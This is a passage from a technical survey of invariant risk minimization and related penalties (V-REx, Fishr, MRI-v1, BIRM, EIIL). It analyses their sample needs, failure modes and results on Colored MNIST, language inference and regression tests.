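The same paper gives the first analysis of how much data IRM needs. It relaxes the constraint, accepting any predictor whose squared IRMv1 gradient, averaged over environments, is at most $\epsilon$. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of candidate predictors, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure, and $L$ and $L'$ upper limits on the loss and its gradient for a single example. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible training risk, ERM needs no more than

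$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. For linear data with confounders or effects of the label among the inputs, IRM needs no more than

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

to land within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor. Halving that distance takes sixteen times the data. ERM stays biased on such data however many examples it gets. Under covariate shift both methods converge to the right predictor, and for a large set of candidates their requirements are nearly equal.

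These are loose upper limits. With squared loss and outputs between −1 and 1, $L'$ is 2. Rejecting the color-only predictor $0.7 \cdot X_2$ in the two-bit model requires an $\epsilon$ below 0.0049, the predictor's squared gradient. For 1,000 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the formula then gives a limit of over 100 million images, while IRM does reasonably well on Colored MNIST with 50,000.

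The guarantee of closeness to the invariant predictor also needs additive noise and environments in general position, which colored digits do not provide. A broader result in the paper drops those assumptions but promises less: with enough data, the solution on the sample will be nearly as good as the solution of the same relaxed problem with unlimited data. If that solution uses color, as in the counterexample where the scalar version of IRM does worse than ERM, more data only makes the bad outcome more certain. The amount required also grows without limit as any candidate's penalty approaches the threshold $\epsilon$, which is hard to avoid with a flexible network. (Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected an error in the proof of the linear result. The conclusion did not change.)

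*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for a different task, choosing which of $d$ given variables predict the label in a stable way. The guarantee requires a clear margin between stable and unstable sets of variables. The number of variables adds only a term proportional to $\log d$ to the data required, while estimating the distributions that the method compares adds more. The result does not transfer directly to a network working on pixels, because the network is not given "digit" and "color" as separate variables.

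### Sampling noise and exact invariance

In a finite sample, no relation is exactly the same in two environments. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments that have label noise of 0.25 and color flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these exact values, IRM finds the digit-only predictor. They then change the label noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the flip rates to 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302, to imitate sampling error. With about 7,500 images per environment, chance typically shifts label noise by half a percentage point.

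The digit-only predictor $d \cdot X_1$ now has zero gradient at $d = 0.51$ in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single nonzero value works for all three. Giving color some weight too does not help, because two weights would have to satisfy three equations. The scalar version of IRM therefore returns the predictor that always outputs zero. Under the exact definition, even a constant predictor usually fails, because the average label differs slightly from sample to sample.

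The damage is milder with two environments. At 25,000 images each, chance makes their label noise differ by about 0.4 percentage points. In the two-bit model, a color weight of about ±0.04 offsets this difference, so a useful predictor with zero gradient still exists.

IRMv1 does not require exact zeros, so it can tolerate some noise. Kamath and colleagues found that its solutions on the perturbed environments stayed close to those on the exact ones while $\lambda$ was small, then jumped to the zero predictor. The jump occurs at a $\lambda$ of roughly 10,000 according to the two-bit formulas.

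They suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the number of images $n$, but not too fast. A rough limit follows from the noise in the penalty. The digit-only predictor's squared gradient averages $0.1875/n$ in each environment through chance alone, and its loss is 0.125 below that of the zero predictor. The two balance at

$$\lambda = \frac{0.125\,n}{0.1875} \approx 0.67\,n$$

which is about 17,000 for 25,000 images. The original experiment used 91,257. It probably avoided collapse because it had only two environments and because the warm-up started the network far from zero.

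### Networks that memorize their training data

A large network has the opposite problem, because it can satisfy the constraint too easily. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose a network has zero loss on every training example. No other classifier on the same features could do better in any environment, so the network satisfies the IRM constraint and solves the IRM problem whatever features it uses. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, as it is for a color rule on a fixed-color split, so the objective is the same as ERM's.

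The argument requires only a finite dataset and a network with enough capacity. It also applies to V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss across environments. It does not show that training will reach such a solution, and a cross-entropy loss approaches zero without reaching it.

Lin and colleagues trained ERM networks on 10,000 and 20,000 colored digits and measured a V-REx penalty without applying it. They also tracked the share of test images on which changing the color could change the prediction. Both measures rose early, as the network learned color. The penalty then fell to nearly zero as the network memorized its training images, but color still affected 60% to 70% of predictions. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. When the researchers applied the IRM penalties during training, the penalties also fell to zero, but color still affected 20% to 40%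 of predictions.

The next table gives their test accuracies in percent on the original color settings. BIRM is their own method.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | BIRM | Grayscale baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 30,000 | 11.1 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
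| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

IRMv1 loses more than 40 points of accuracy between the largest and smallest training sets, while the grayscale baseline loses only eight. A model can therefore still learn the digits from 5,000 images, but IRMv1 no longer separates them from color. Ahuja and colleagues found a similar decline on the original recipe, with results that correspond to accuracies of 40% at 10,000 images and 25% at 5,000.

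Memorization does not fully explain why IRMv1 does worse with less data. Lin and colleagues also ran a linear regression with four inputs, which cannot memorize hundreds of examples. IRMv1's test error still rose from 2.2 with 5,000 examples to 13.8 with 500, while ERM's stayed near 28. Sampling noise is the more likely cause of that rise.

Ordinary ways of limiting memorization help only a little. With 10,000 images, IRMv1 without weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) reached 95% accuracy in training and 22% in the test. The usual weight decay of 0.001 gave 86% and 36%. Raising it to 0.01 gave 65% and 50%, and 0.1 gave about 50% on both, the level of random guessing. Stopping training early added six points of test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.001 and one point with 0.01. Stronger regularization made the network rely less on color but did not make it learn the digit.

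That result can be compared with the recommendation in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) to use strong regularization when data are scarce. The paper is purely theoretical and does not analyze IRM. Its bound on the test loss includes a term for the distance between training and test distributions, which neither data nor regularization can reduce. For the original color settings, that term alone is about 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so the bound provides no guarantee. The proof also rescales the error in a standard concentration inequality but not the accompanying stability term, which makes the rest of the bound look much tighter than the argument supports.

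### The Bayesian remedy

BIRM replaces the single classifier on top of the features with a *posterior*, a probability distribution over classifiers given the data. It estimates one posterior from all the environments together and one from each environment separately. The penalty for an environment is how much better its own posterior predicts its labels than the shared one does. If the features are invariant, the posteriors converge as the data grow and the penalty goes to zero. But if the features include color, the best classifier differs between environments, so the posteriors remain different.

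Averaging over many classifiers makes it less likely that one exact fit to the training images hides that difference. Two shortcuts limit the computation. The method estimates each environment's posterior with a single gradient step from the shared posterior, and it uses the same random draws for both posteriors, so much of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Training takes 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 on colored digits and 1.1 times as long with a larger image network.

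With 10,000 images, BIRM scored 66.7% in training and 66.4% in testing, less than a point below the grayscale baseline. On harder images, CIFAR photographs paired with a digit as the spurious cue, it scored 59.3%, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 39.5% for ERM.

### Natural language inference

The same limits appear outside images. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Datasets for this task contain shortcuts. For example, negation words in the hypothesis suggest a contradiction, and words shared by both sentences suggest implication.

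The experiments began with an artificial task built like Colored MNIST, then moved to real text, first with an added marker word that usually predicted the label and then with shortcuts already present in the text. In most experiments, the shortcut was right 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the artificial task used 80% and 90%. The table gives results on test examples where the shortcut always predicts the wrong label.

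| Data and shortcut | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial strings, added character | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real text, added marker word | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Real text, clues in the hypothesis | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Real text, word overlap (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks from 100 points to between one and four. For word overlap, the gap is smaller than the 3.9-point standard deviation of IRM's results across runs. With the marker word, a model trained on text without markers scored about 89%, while the marker was right 80% of the time on average. The sentences predicted the label better than the marker did, so ERM had little need for the marker, and IRM still used it to some extent.

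Dranker and colleagues made environments for the natural shortcuts by selecting examples. They trained a model that saw only the shortcut, sorted examples by whether its prediction was right, and sampled from the groups in different proportions. If the two sentences determine the label, then the label given the whole text is the same in both environments, and with unlimited data ERM would do as well as IRM. Human annotators agreed less often on the misleading examples, so the sentences do not determine every label, but the small gains are about what we would expect from this kind of selection.

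Dranker and colleagues then varied three factors one at a time:

- *Prevalence* is the share of examples that contain the shortcut at all. It is 100% in Colored MNIST, about 82% for clues in the hypothesis and 52% for word overlap. IRM improved on misleading examples as prevalence rose.
- *Strength* is how often the shortcut gives the right label. As it rose, ERM got worse quickly and most IRM runs got worse more slowly.
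- With small training sets, ERM did better than IRM on both natural shortcuts. For word overlap, IRM led only at the largest size tested. With the marker word, IRM matched or beat ERM at every size.

They conclude that IRM tends to outperform ERM when the shortcut is common and strong and the training set is large. Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy. IRM did no better than ERM on one outside test set built to expose shortcuts, and did worse on another.

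### Rescaling the weights

Changing the scale of the true weights can also reverse the ranking. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) modified the regression test with causes and effects from the original IRM paper. The usual version sets the true weights on the causes to 1, but they drew the weights from a normal distribution centered on zero, with a scale parameter of either 0.35 or 0.1. They ran four variants of the test, with and without a hidden confounder and with two patterns of noise. IRM beat ERM in all four variants at 0.35, but lost to it in all four at 0.1.

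Xiao and Madhyastha connect this to the fixed classifier in IRMv1, which suits true weights near 1. Since the representation can absorb any scale, the fixed classifier should affect only how easily training finds the solution. Smaller weights between the outcome and its effects also make those effects less informative, so ERM probably relies on them less. The change in balance between loss and penalty probably contributes too. If the outcome and all predictions shrink by a factor $s$, the squared loss shrinks by $s^2$ and the squared gradient by $s^4$. At a tenth of the scale and the same $\lambda$, the penalty counts for a hundredth as much relative to the loss. This would move IRM toward ERM but would not make it worse, so imperfect optimization is probably involved too.

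Anyone who runs IRM on a regression problem should therefore standardize the outcome before choosing $\lambda$. This problem does not arise with colored digits because the labels are fixed at two values.

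## Changing the penalty or the environments when IRM does not win

When IRMv1 fails to beat ERM on colored digits, an experimenter can replace the penalty or look for better environments. Three published penalties rule out the color-using predictors that IRMv1's penalty allows, but networks trained with them score at most a few points higher than a well-run IRMv1. Other methods need no environment labels but assume something about which feature is spurious. If every training image has a color label, ERM on color-balanced data is simpler than any of these methods and probably more accurate.

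### Three other penalties

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), adds to the ordinary loss $\lambda$ times the variance of the environments' losses. In the two-bit model, take a weighted sum $aX_1 + bX_2$ of digit class and color. Write $A = 1 - 2\alpha$ for the digit's correlation with the label and $B_e = 1 - 2p_e$ for the color's. The squared loss is then

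$$R^e = \tfrac12(a^2 + b^2 + 1) - aA - b\,B_e\,(1 - aA)$$

Only the last term depends on the environment, so two environments with different flip rates have equal losses only if $b = 0$ or $a = 1/A$. Setting $a = 1/A$ makes the digit weight overconfident (2 in the original benchmark) and always gives a higher loss than the digit-only predictor. A strong V-REx penalty therefore leads to the digit-only predictor at any level of label noise below one half.

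Fishr compares gradients instead of losses. For each image, Ramé and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They then take the variance of these gradients within each environment, one number per weight, and call the resulting list $v_e$. With $\bar v$ as the mean of these lists over the environments, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \| v_e - \bar v \|^2$$

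"Fishr: Invariant Gradient Variances for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that the part of its penalty belonging to the network's final bias (the constant added to the output) compares the environments' mean squared errors. In the two-bit model with squared loss, the gradient for this bias is $f - Y$, the output minus the label. Its average is zero by symmetry, so its variance is the mean squared error, $2R^e$. Fishr therefore contains a form of V-REx and rejects the same color-using predictors.

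IRM requires images with the same output to have the same average label in every environment. Huh and Baidya reverse this condition, requiring images with the same label to have the same average output in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of output times label be equal across environments. For the weighted sum, that average is $aA + bB_e$, so the condition holds exactly when $b = 0$.

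The next table shows the results of all four checks on the earlier counterexample, with label noise of 0.1 and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. The last three columns give the difference between the two environments in the quantity each method compares.

| Predictor | IRMv1 gradients | Loss (V-REx) | Gradient variance of the bias (Fishr) | Output times label (MRI-v1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ±0.0013 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
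| Color-using IRMv1 solution | 0 and 0 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Digit only | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the three alternatives, the color-using solution violates the condition more than ERM does.

They also remove the barrier that can trap IRMv1 at a constant output. For every $d$, the predictor $d \cdot X_1$ has the same loss and the same average of output times label in both environments, so a network can increase its digit weight from zero without incurring any penalty.

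The alternatives have stricter requirements than IRM. In the regression example from the start, the correct rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has errors of variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The spurious rule $\hat Y = X_2$ has errors of variance 1 in both, and it is the only weighted sum with equal losses, so a strong V-REx penalty selects it. This fits the finding in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* that IRM succeeds and V-REx does poorly when the noise in the outcome varies. $X_1$ also fails the reciprocal condition, which requires the distributions of the label and the stable features to stay fixed. Colored digits meet these requirements by construction, so the benchmark favors the alternatives.

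### Results against ERM and IRMv1

The table gives test accuracies in percent. All rows use the original label noise and the original three flip rates.

| Setup | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fishr | MRI-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 network, reversed colors, settings tuned for IRM | 14.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 71.2 | |
| V-REx paper, reversed colors, some settings tuned on the test environment | | 66.9 | 68.7 | | |
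| DomainBed average, settings chosen on the test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 68.8 | |
| Convolutional network, reversed colors, fixed $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 10 | 23 | | | 63 |
| Same network, constraint enforced with multipliers | 10 | 66 | | | 65 |

The first and third rows come from Ramé and colleagues, and the last two from Huh and Baidya. The IRM score and error bar in the V-REx paper are identical to those published in 2019, so they are not a new measurement.

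Fishr has the strongest evidence of an improvement over IRM. It beat IRM by almost six points with settings not tuned for it, and its accuracy on gray digits was 70.2%, so reversed color explains little of the gain. The penalty also had the intended effect, cutting the squared difference between the two environments' losses from 0.01 under ERM to 0.000004. (This version applied the penalty to all weights, not only the last layer's.) In DomainBed, Fishr leads IRM by only 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.2.

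Changing how training enforces the constraint made a larger difference. Huh and Baidya tried both the usual penalty with a large fixed $\lambda$ and the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which adds a second term to the objective. This term is a multiplier times the violation itself, and training updates the multiplier as violations accumulate. The method allows penalty weights of 1 to 10 instead of 10,000. It raised IRMv1's accuracy from 23% to 66% but hardly changed MRI-v1's.

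The 23% result reflects an unusual kind of collapse. The average cross-entropy was 0.69, the value for a model that always outputs zero, so the outputs were close to zero, but their signs still mostly followed color. MRI-v1 never collapsed in these experiments, as expected without the barrier.

A second dataset in the same study, with 10% label noise and color flip rates of 0 and 0.2, is closer to the counterexample. With multipliers, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had almost the same accuracy on reversed colors, 91% and 90%, but their cross-entropies were 0.47 and 0.29. ERM trained on data without the color link had a cross-entropy of 0.24. IRMv1 therefore still used color, which could not be seen from accuracy alone. The label noise was probably nearer 5% than the stated 10%, because that ERM network reached 94% accuracy, and a rule that uses only the digit can reach at most 90% with 10% noise.

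Results were less favorable on two collections of photographs, where neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 was more accurate than ERM. Huh and Baidya warn that both methods need environments that overlap substantially.

### Predicting what a penalty will do

*From Objectives to What Models Learn*, published by Wang, He and Cui in August 2026, tries to predict from a penalty's formula how a model's reliance on a shortcut declines as $\lambda$ grows. Its method comes from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes a magnet near the temperature where its magnetism appears. The theory expands the energy in powers of the magnetization and keeps only the lowest ones. The paper expands the training objective in the same way, in powers of the model's reliance on the shortcut.

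The simplest version has one feature $X$ and a prediction $w\theta X$. The two weights $w$ and $\theta$ stand for two layers of a network, and $\beta = w\theta$ is the total reliance on the feature. With ordinary weight decay of strength $\mu$, and after $\theta$ has adjusted to $w$, the objective near zero is a constant plus

$$\tfrac12\, r\, w^2 + \tfrac14\, u\, w^4 + \dots$$

If $r$ is positive, $w = 0$ is stable and the model does not use the feature. If $r$ is negative, $w$ grows until the fourth-power term stops it. A penalty that contributes to the $w^2$ term can make $r$ positive at a finite strength and remove the shortcut completely. A penalty whose lowest-order term is $w^4$ does not change the sign of $r$, so it only shrinks the shortcut.

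In the simplest model the result is exact. Let $a$ be the average of $XY$, $m$ the average of $X^2$, and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. With strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ for the two kinds of penalty, the final reliance is

$$|\beta| = \frac{|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

or zero if the numerator is negative. One of the paper's test cases has $a = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$. Without a penalty the reliance is 0.133. It reaches exactly zero at $\lambda_2 = 1.05$, but at $\lambda_4 = 100$ it is still 0.003.

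The paper expands the published penalties in the same way and makes these predictions:

| Method | Predicted effect on a shortcut as $\lambda$ grows |
|---|---|
| Matching average features between environments | Disappears at a finite strength |
| IGA, which penalizes differences in average gradients | Disappears at a finite strength, along a more complicated path |
| V-REx and Fishr | Shrinks steadily but never quite reaches zero |
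| IRMv1 | May shrink and grow again, with sharp drops at large strengths |
| Fish and MLDG, which reward gradients that point the same way | Shrinks at small strengths, becomes unstable at large ones |
| ERM and Mixup | No systematic removal |

IGA comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi, whose three-color digits appeared earlier.

IRMv1's prediction follows from its formula. With $c_e$ as the average of $XY$ in environment $e$ and $q_e$ as the average of $X^2$, the penalty is the mean over environments of $(q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta)^2$. For color in the two-bit model, $c_e = 1 - 2p_e$ and $q_e = 1$. On the original flip rates this gives

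$$0.5\,\beta^2 - 1.4\,\beta^3 + \beta^4$$

Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, the first term is of fourth order in them, so IRMv1 cannot make zero reliance on color stable at a finite strength. The negative middle term produces the irregular path. The penalty rises to 0.016 at a color weight of 0.37, then falls to 0.005 at 0.69, which is close to the best weight for a color-only rule. A model that starts near 0.69 must pass through the higher penalty at 0.37 before its color weight can reach zero, so the weight can stay the same and then drop suddenly.

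The first coefficient, 0.5, also helps explain collapse. It is the average of $c_e^2$ for color, and this average is large for any predictive feature, stable or not. For the digit it is 0.25, so when the model barely relies on either feature, IRMv1 discourages using the digit as well as the color. V-REx replaces this average with the variance of $c_e$, provided that always predicting zero has the same loss in every environment, as it does here. That variance is 0.01 for color and zero for the digit.

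The table is of limited use for choosing a penalty. Matching average features can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's average differs between environments. In Colored MNIST, each color covers about half the images in every environment, so matching averages cannot remove color. CORAL, which matches the averages and covariances of features, scored 58.6% in the DomainBed comparison above, against 57.8% for ERM.

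### The corner-marker experiment

Wang, He and Cui tested their predictions on MNIST with a bright marker in the corner of the image instead of color. The label noise was the usual 25%. Across the four training environments, the marker matched the label on 83% to 87% of the images, a narrower range than the 80% and 90% of Colored MNIST. In the test environment, it matched on 15%. The marker's overall frequency also varied between environments, which gave the feature-matching methods a difference they could use.

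The paper reports AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with label 1 a higher score than a random image with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a rule that identifies every digit correctly gives 0.75 because the labels are noisy. The table shows means over five runs for selected penalty strengths. *Marker response* is how much the output changes when the marker appears, relative to ERM.

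| Training images | Method | Marker response | AUC on reversed marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits in every environment | ERM | 1 | 0.215 |
| | V-REx, $\lambda = 30{,}000$ | 0.006 | 0.735 |
| | Fishr, $\lambda = 30{,}000{,}000$ | 0.008 | 0.735 |
| | Matching averages, $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.010 | 0.734 |
| Different digits in each environment | ERM | 1 | 0.217 |
| | V-REx, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 0.088 | 0.545 |
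| | Fishr, $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.150 | 0.552 |

When the environments used the same digit images, IRMv1 began to lose the digit earlier than the three penalties in the table. When the images differed, as they realistically would, removing the marker damaged the digit more. Those environments were also a quarter of the size, so the extra damage may have come from the mismatched images, the smaller number of images, or both.

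These results agree with the theory's account of IRMv1, but they don't fairly test how well IRMv1 can do. All the methods were trained without a warm-up and on batches of 128 images per environment. Both choices hurt IRMv1 in particular, for the reasons given earlier.

### Inferring environments from an ERM model

If the data come without environment labels, an algorithm can try to construct environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposed a method known as EIIL, which works in three steps:

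1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the images into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with an invariant-learning method such as IRM on those environments.

We can see what the second step does in the two-bit model, where an image with output $f$ contributes $f^2 - fY$ to the gradient. As long as the outputs lie between −1 and 1, this contribution is negative when the prediction has the right sign and positive when it has the wrong one. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment holds the images that the reference model gets right and the other holds those it gets wrong.

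On the original benchmark, ERM predicts from color, so the first inferred environment contains the images whose color matches the label and the second contains the rest. The color-flip rates are therefore 0 and 1. Color flips are independent of label flips, so the digit still matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. For the color-only predictor $0.7 \cdot X_2$, the squared gradients add up to 1.46, about 150 times as much as in the original environments. This larger sum probably explains why the inferred environments can work better than the original ones.

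*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that EIIL outperforms IRM on Colored MNIST with the usual 25% label noise, although IRM receives the environment labels and EIIL does not. Alesiani and colleagues reused the method and found that inferred environments can work better with IRMv1 than the hand-made ones. The method also let them train on data from a single original environment.

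*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports that EIIL fails when label noise is below 0.1. At that level, the digit predicts the label better than color does, and ERM performs well. The reference model's errors are then the images with flipped labels, so the digit always matches the label in one inferred environment and never does in the other. Color has the same relation to the label in both, so IRM discards the digit and keeps the color.

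Neither work gives a general method for choosing the reference model. Both suggest using one whose accuracy drops sharply from the training data to a validation set with a different distribution, but this again requires data from a second environment.

### Deceptive Risk Minimization

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses the order in which the data were collected. If conditions changed during collection, a statistical detector can pick up the change in the images. The method trains a network whose features hide this change, so that their sequence looks like independent draws from one distribution.

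The detector measures the distance between each image's features and those of the most similar image with the same label seen so far. It then ranks this distance among the earlier ones. If the distribution has not shifted, every rank is equally likely. The detector places imaginary bets against the ranks being equally likely, and its winnings grow quickly if the distribution has changed. Smoothing the ranking steps makes these winnings differentiable, so training can add them to the ordinary loss as a penalty.

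For the colored digits, Majumdar used a flip rate of 0.1 in the first half of the training sequence, 0.4 in the second half and 0.9 in the test data, with 25% label noise. The method performed about as well as IRM, although only IRM was given the point where the flip rate changed. ERM's accuracy collapsed. This problem is easier than the original benchmark because the gap between the two training flip rates is three times as wide. Their mean also equals the label noise, so color and digit predict the label equally well in the pooled training data.

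A second experiment used two numbers instead of an image as input and increased the flip rate steadily from 0 to 0.3. The method came close to the 75% limit on reversed data. Majumdar points out that IRM does not directly apply to continuous change. But anyone who knows the order could split the sequence in half and run IRM on the halves as two environments, with average flip rates of 0.075 and 0.225.

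The method misses any feature that stayed stable during collection and changes only later. It also depends on how strong the detector is, and its results are sensitive to how much the smoothing blurs the ranks. The order of a shuffled dataset, such as MNIST, contains no information about shifts.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

In the pooled Colored MNIST training data, color matches the label on 85% of the images and digit class on 75%, and their mismatches are independent. Color reverses at test time, but another dataset could have the same pooled distribution with the 85% feature stable and the 75% feature reversing. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot choose the stable feature in both.

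Every method for data without environment labels therefore adds an assumption. EIIL assumes that ERM prefers the spurious feature, and Majumdar assumes that the spurious relation changed during data collection.

Environment labels reduce the problem but do not remove it. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* notes that associations in a finite number of training environments do not uniquely determine how sensitive each feature is to the environment. Some of the paper's cleanest results come from penalties that require knowing the true sensitivities in advance, which is impossible in a real application.

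### Rebalancing the colors

If color is known to be the problem and is recorded for every image, the simplest remedy is to make it uninformative by giving the two colors equal total weight within each label, then training with ERM. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, 85% of images have the matching color. These images each get a weight of $0.5/0.85 = 0.59$, and the rest get $0.5/0.15 = 3.33$. The weighted color flip rate is then 0.5, and the ideal ERM predictor becomes $0.5 \cdot X_1$.

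Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives how strongly training pulls a model toward a shortcut. For logistic loss, a noise-free stable feature with weight $w_Z$, and no weight yet on the shortcut, the pull is

$$\frac{\bar\rho}{1 + e^{w_Z}}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training. Rebalancing sets $\bar\rho$ to zero, which removes the pull. When the stable feature is noisy, Li proves that ERM with weight decay follows the shortcut under the condition given earlier, a mean flip rate below the label noise.

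The closest published measurement to rebalanced ERM comes from Huh and Baidya, who trained a reference model with ERM on digits whose color had no link to the label. It scored 74% on reversed colors, compared with 66% for IRMv1 and 65% for MRI-v1 with the same network. Rebalanced ERM should score slightly lower than the reference model, because reweighting puts half the total weight on 7,500 images. The usual formula for unequal weights gives the 50,000 images an effective sample size of about 25,500. Lin and colleagues trained grayscale networks on 20,000 to 30,000 images, and these scored about 70%, which is a reasonable guess for rebalanced ERM.

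EIIL comes close to doing the same thing. The environments it infers on Colored MNIST follow the swapped-color design described earlier, where weighting them equally cancels the color cue without any penalty. A comparison between EIIL and IRM on this benchmark should therefore include ERM with equal weights on the inferred environments.

Rebalancing needs some images with the less common color, so it is impossible on a fixed-color split with the same colors everywhere, and it relies on very few images when 99.9% have the matching color. It also has to balance the right groups. In the confounded dataset of Ahuja and colleagues, color is linked to the label flips instead of the label itself, so balancing colors within each label would leave that link in place. One would have to balance them within each combination of digit class and label.
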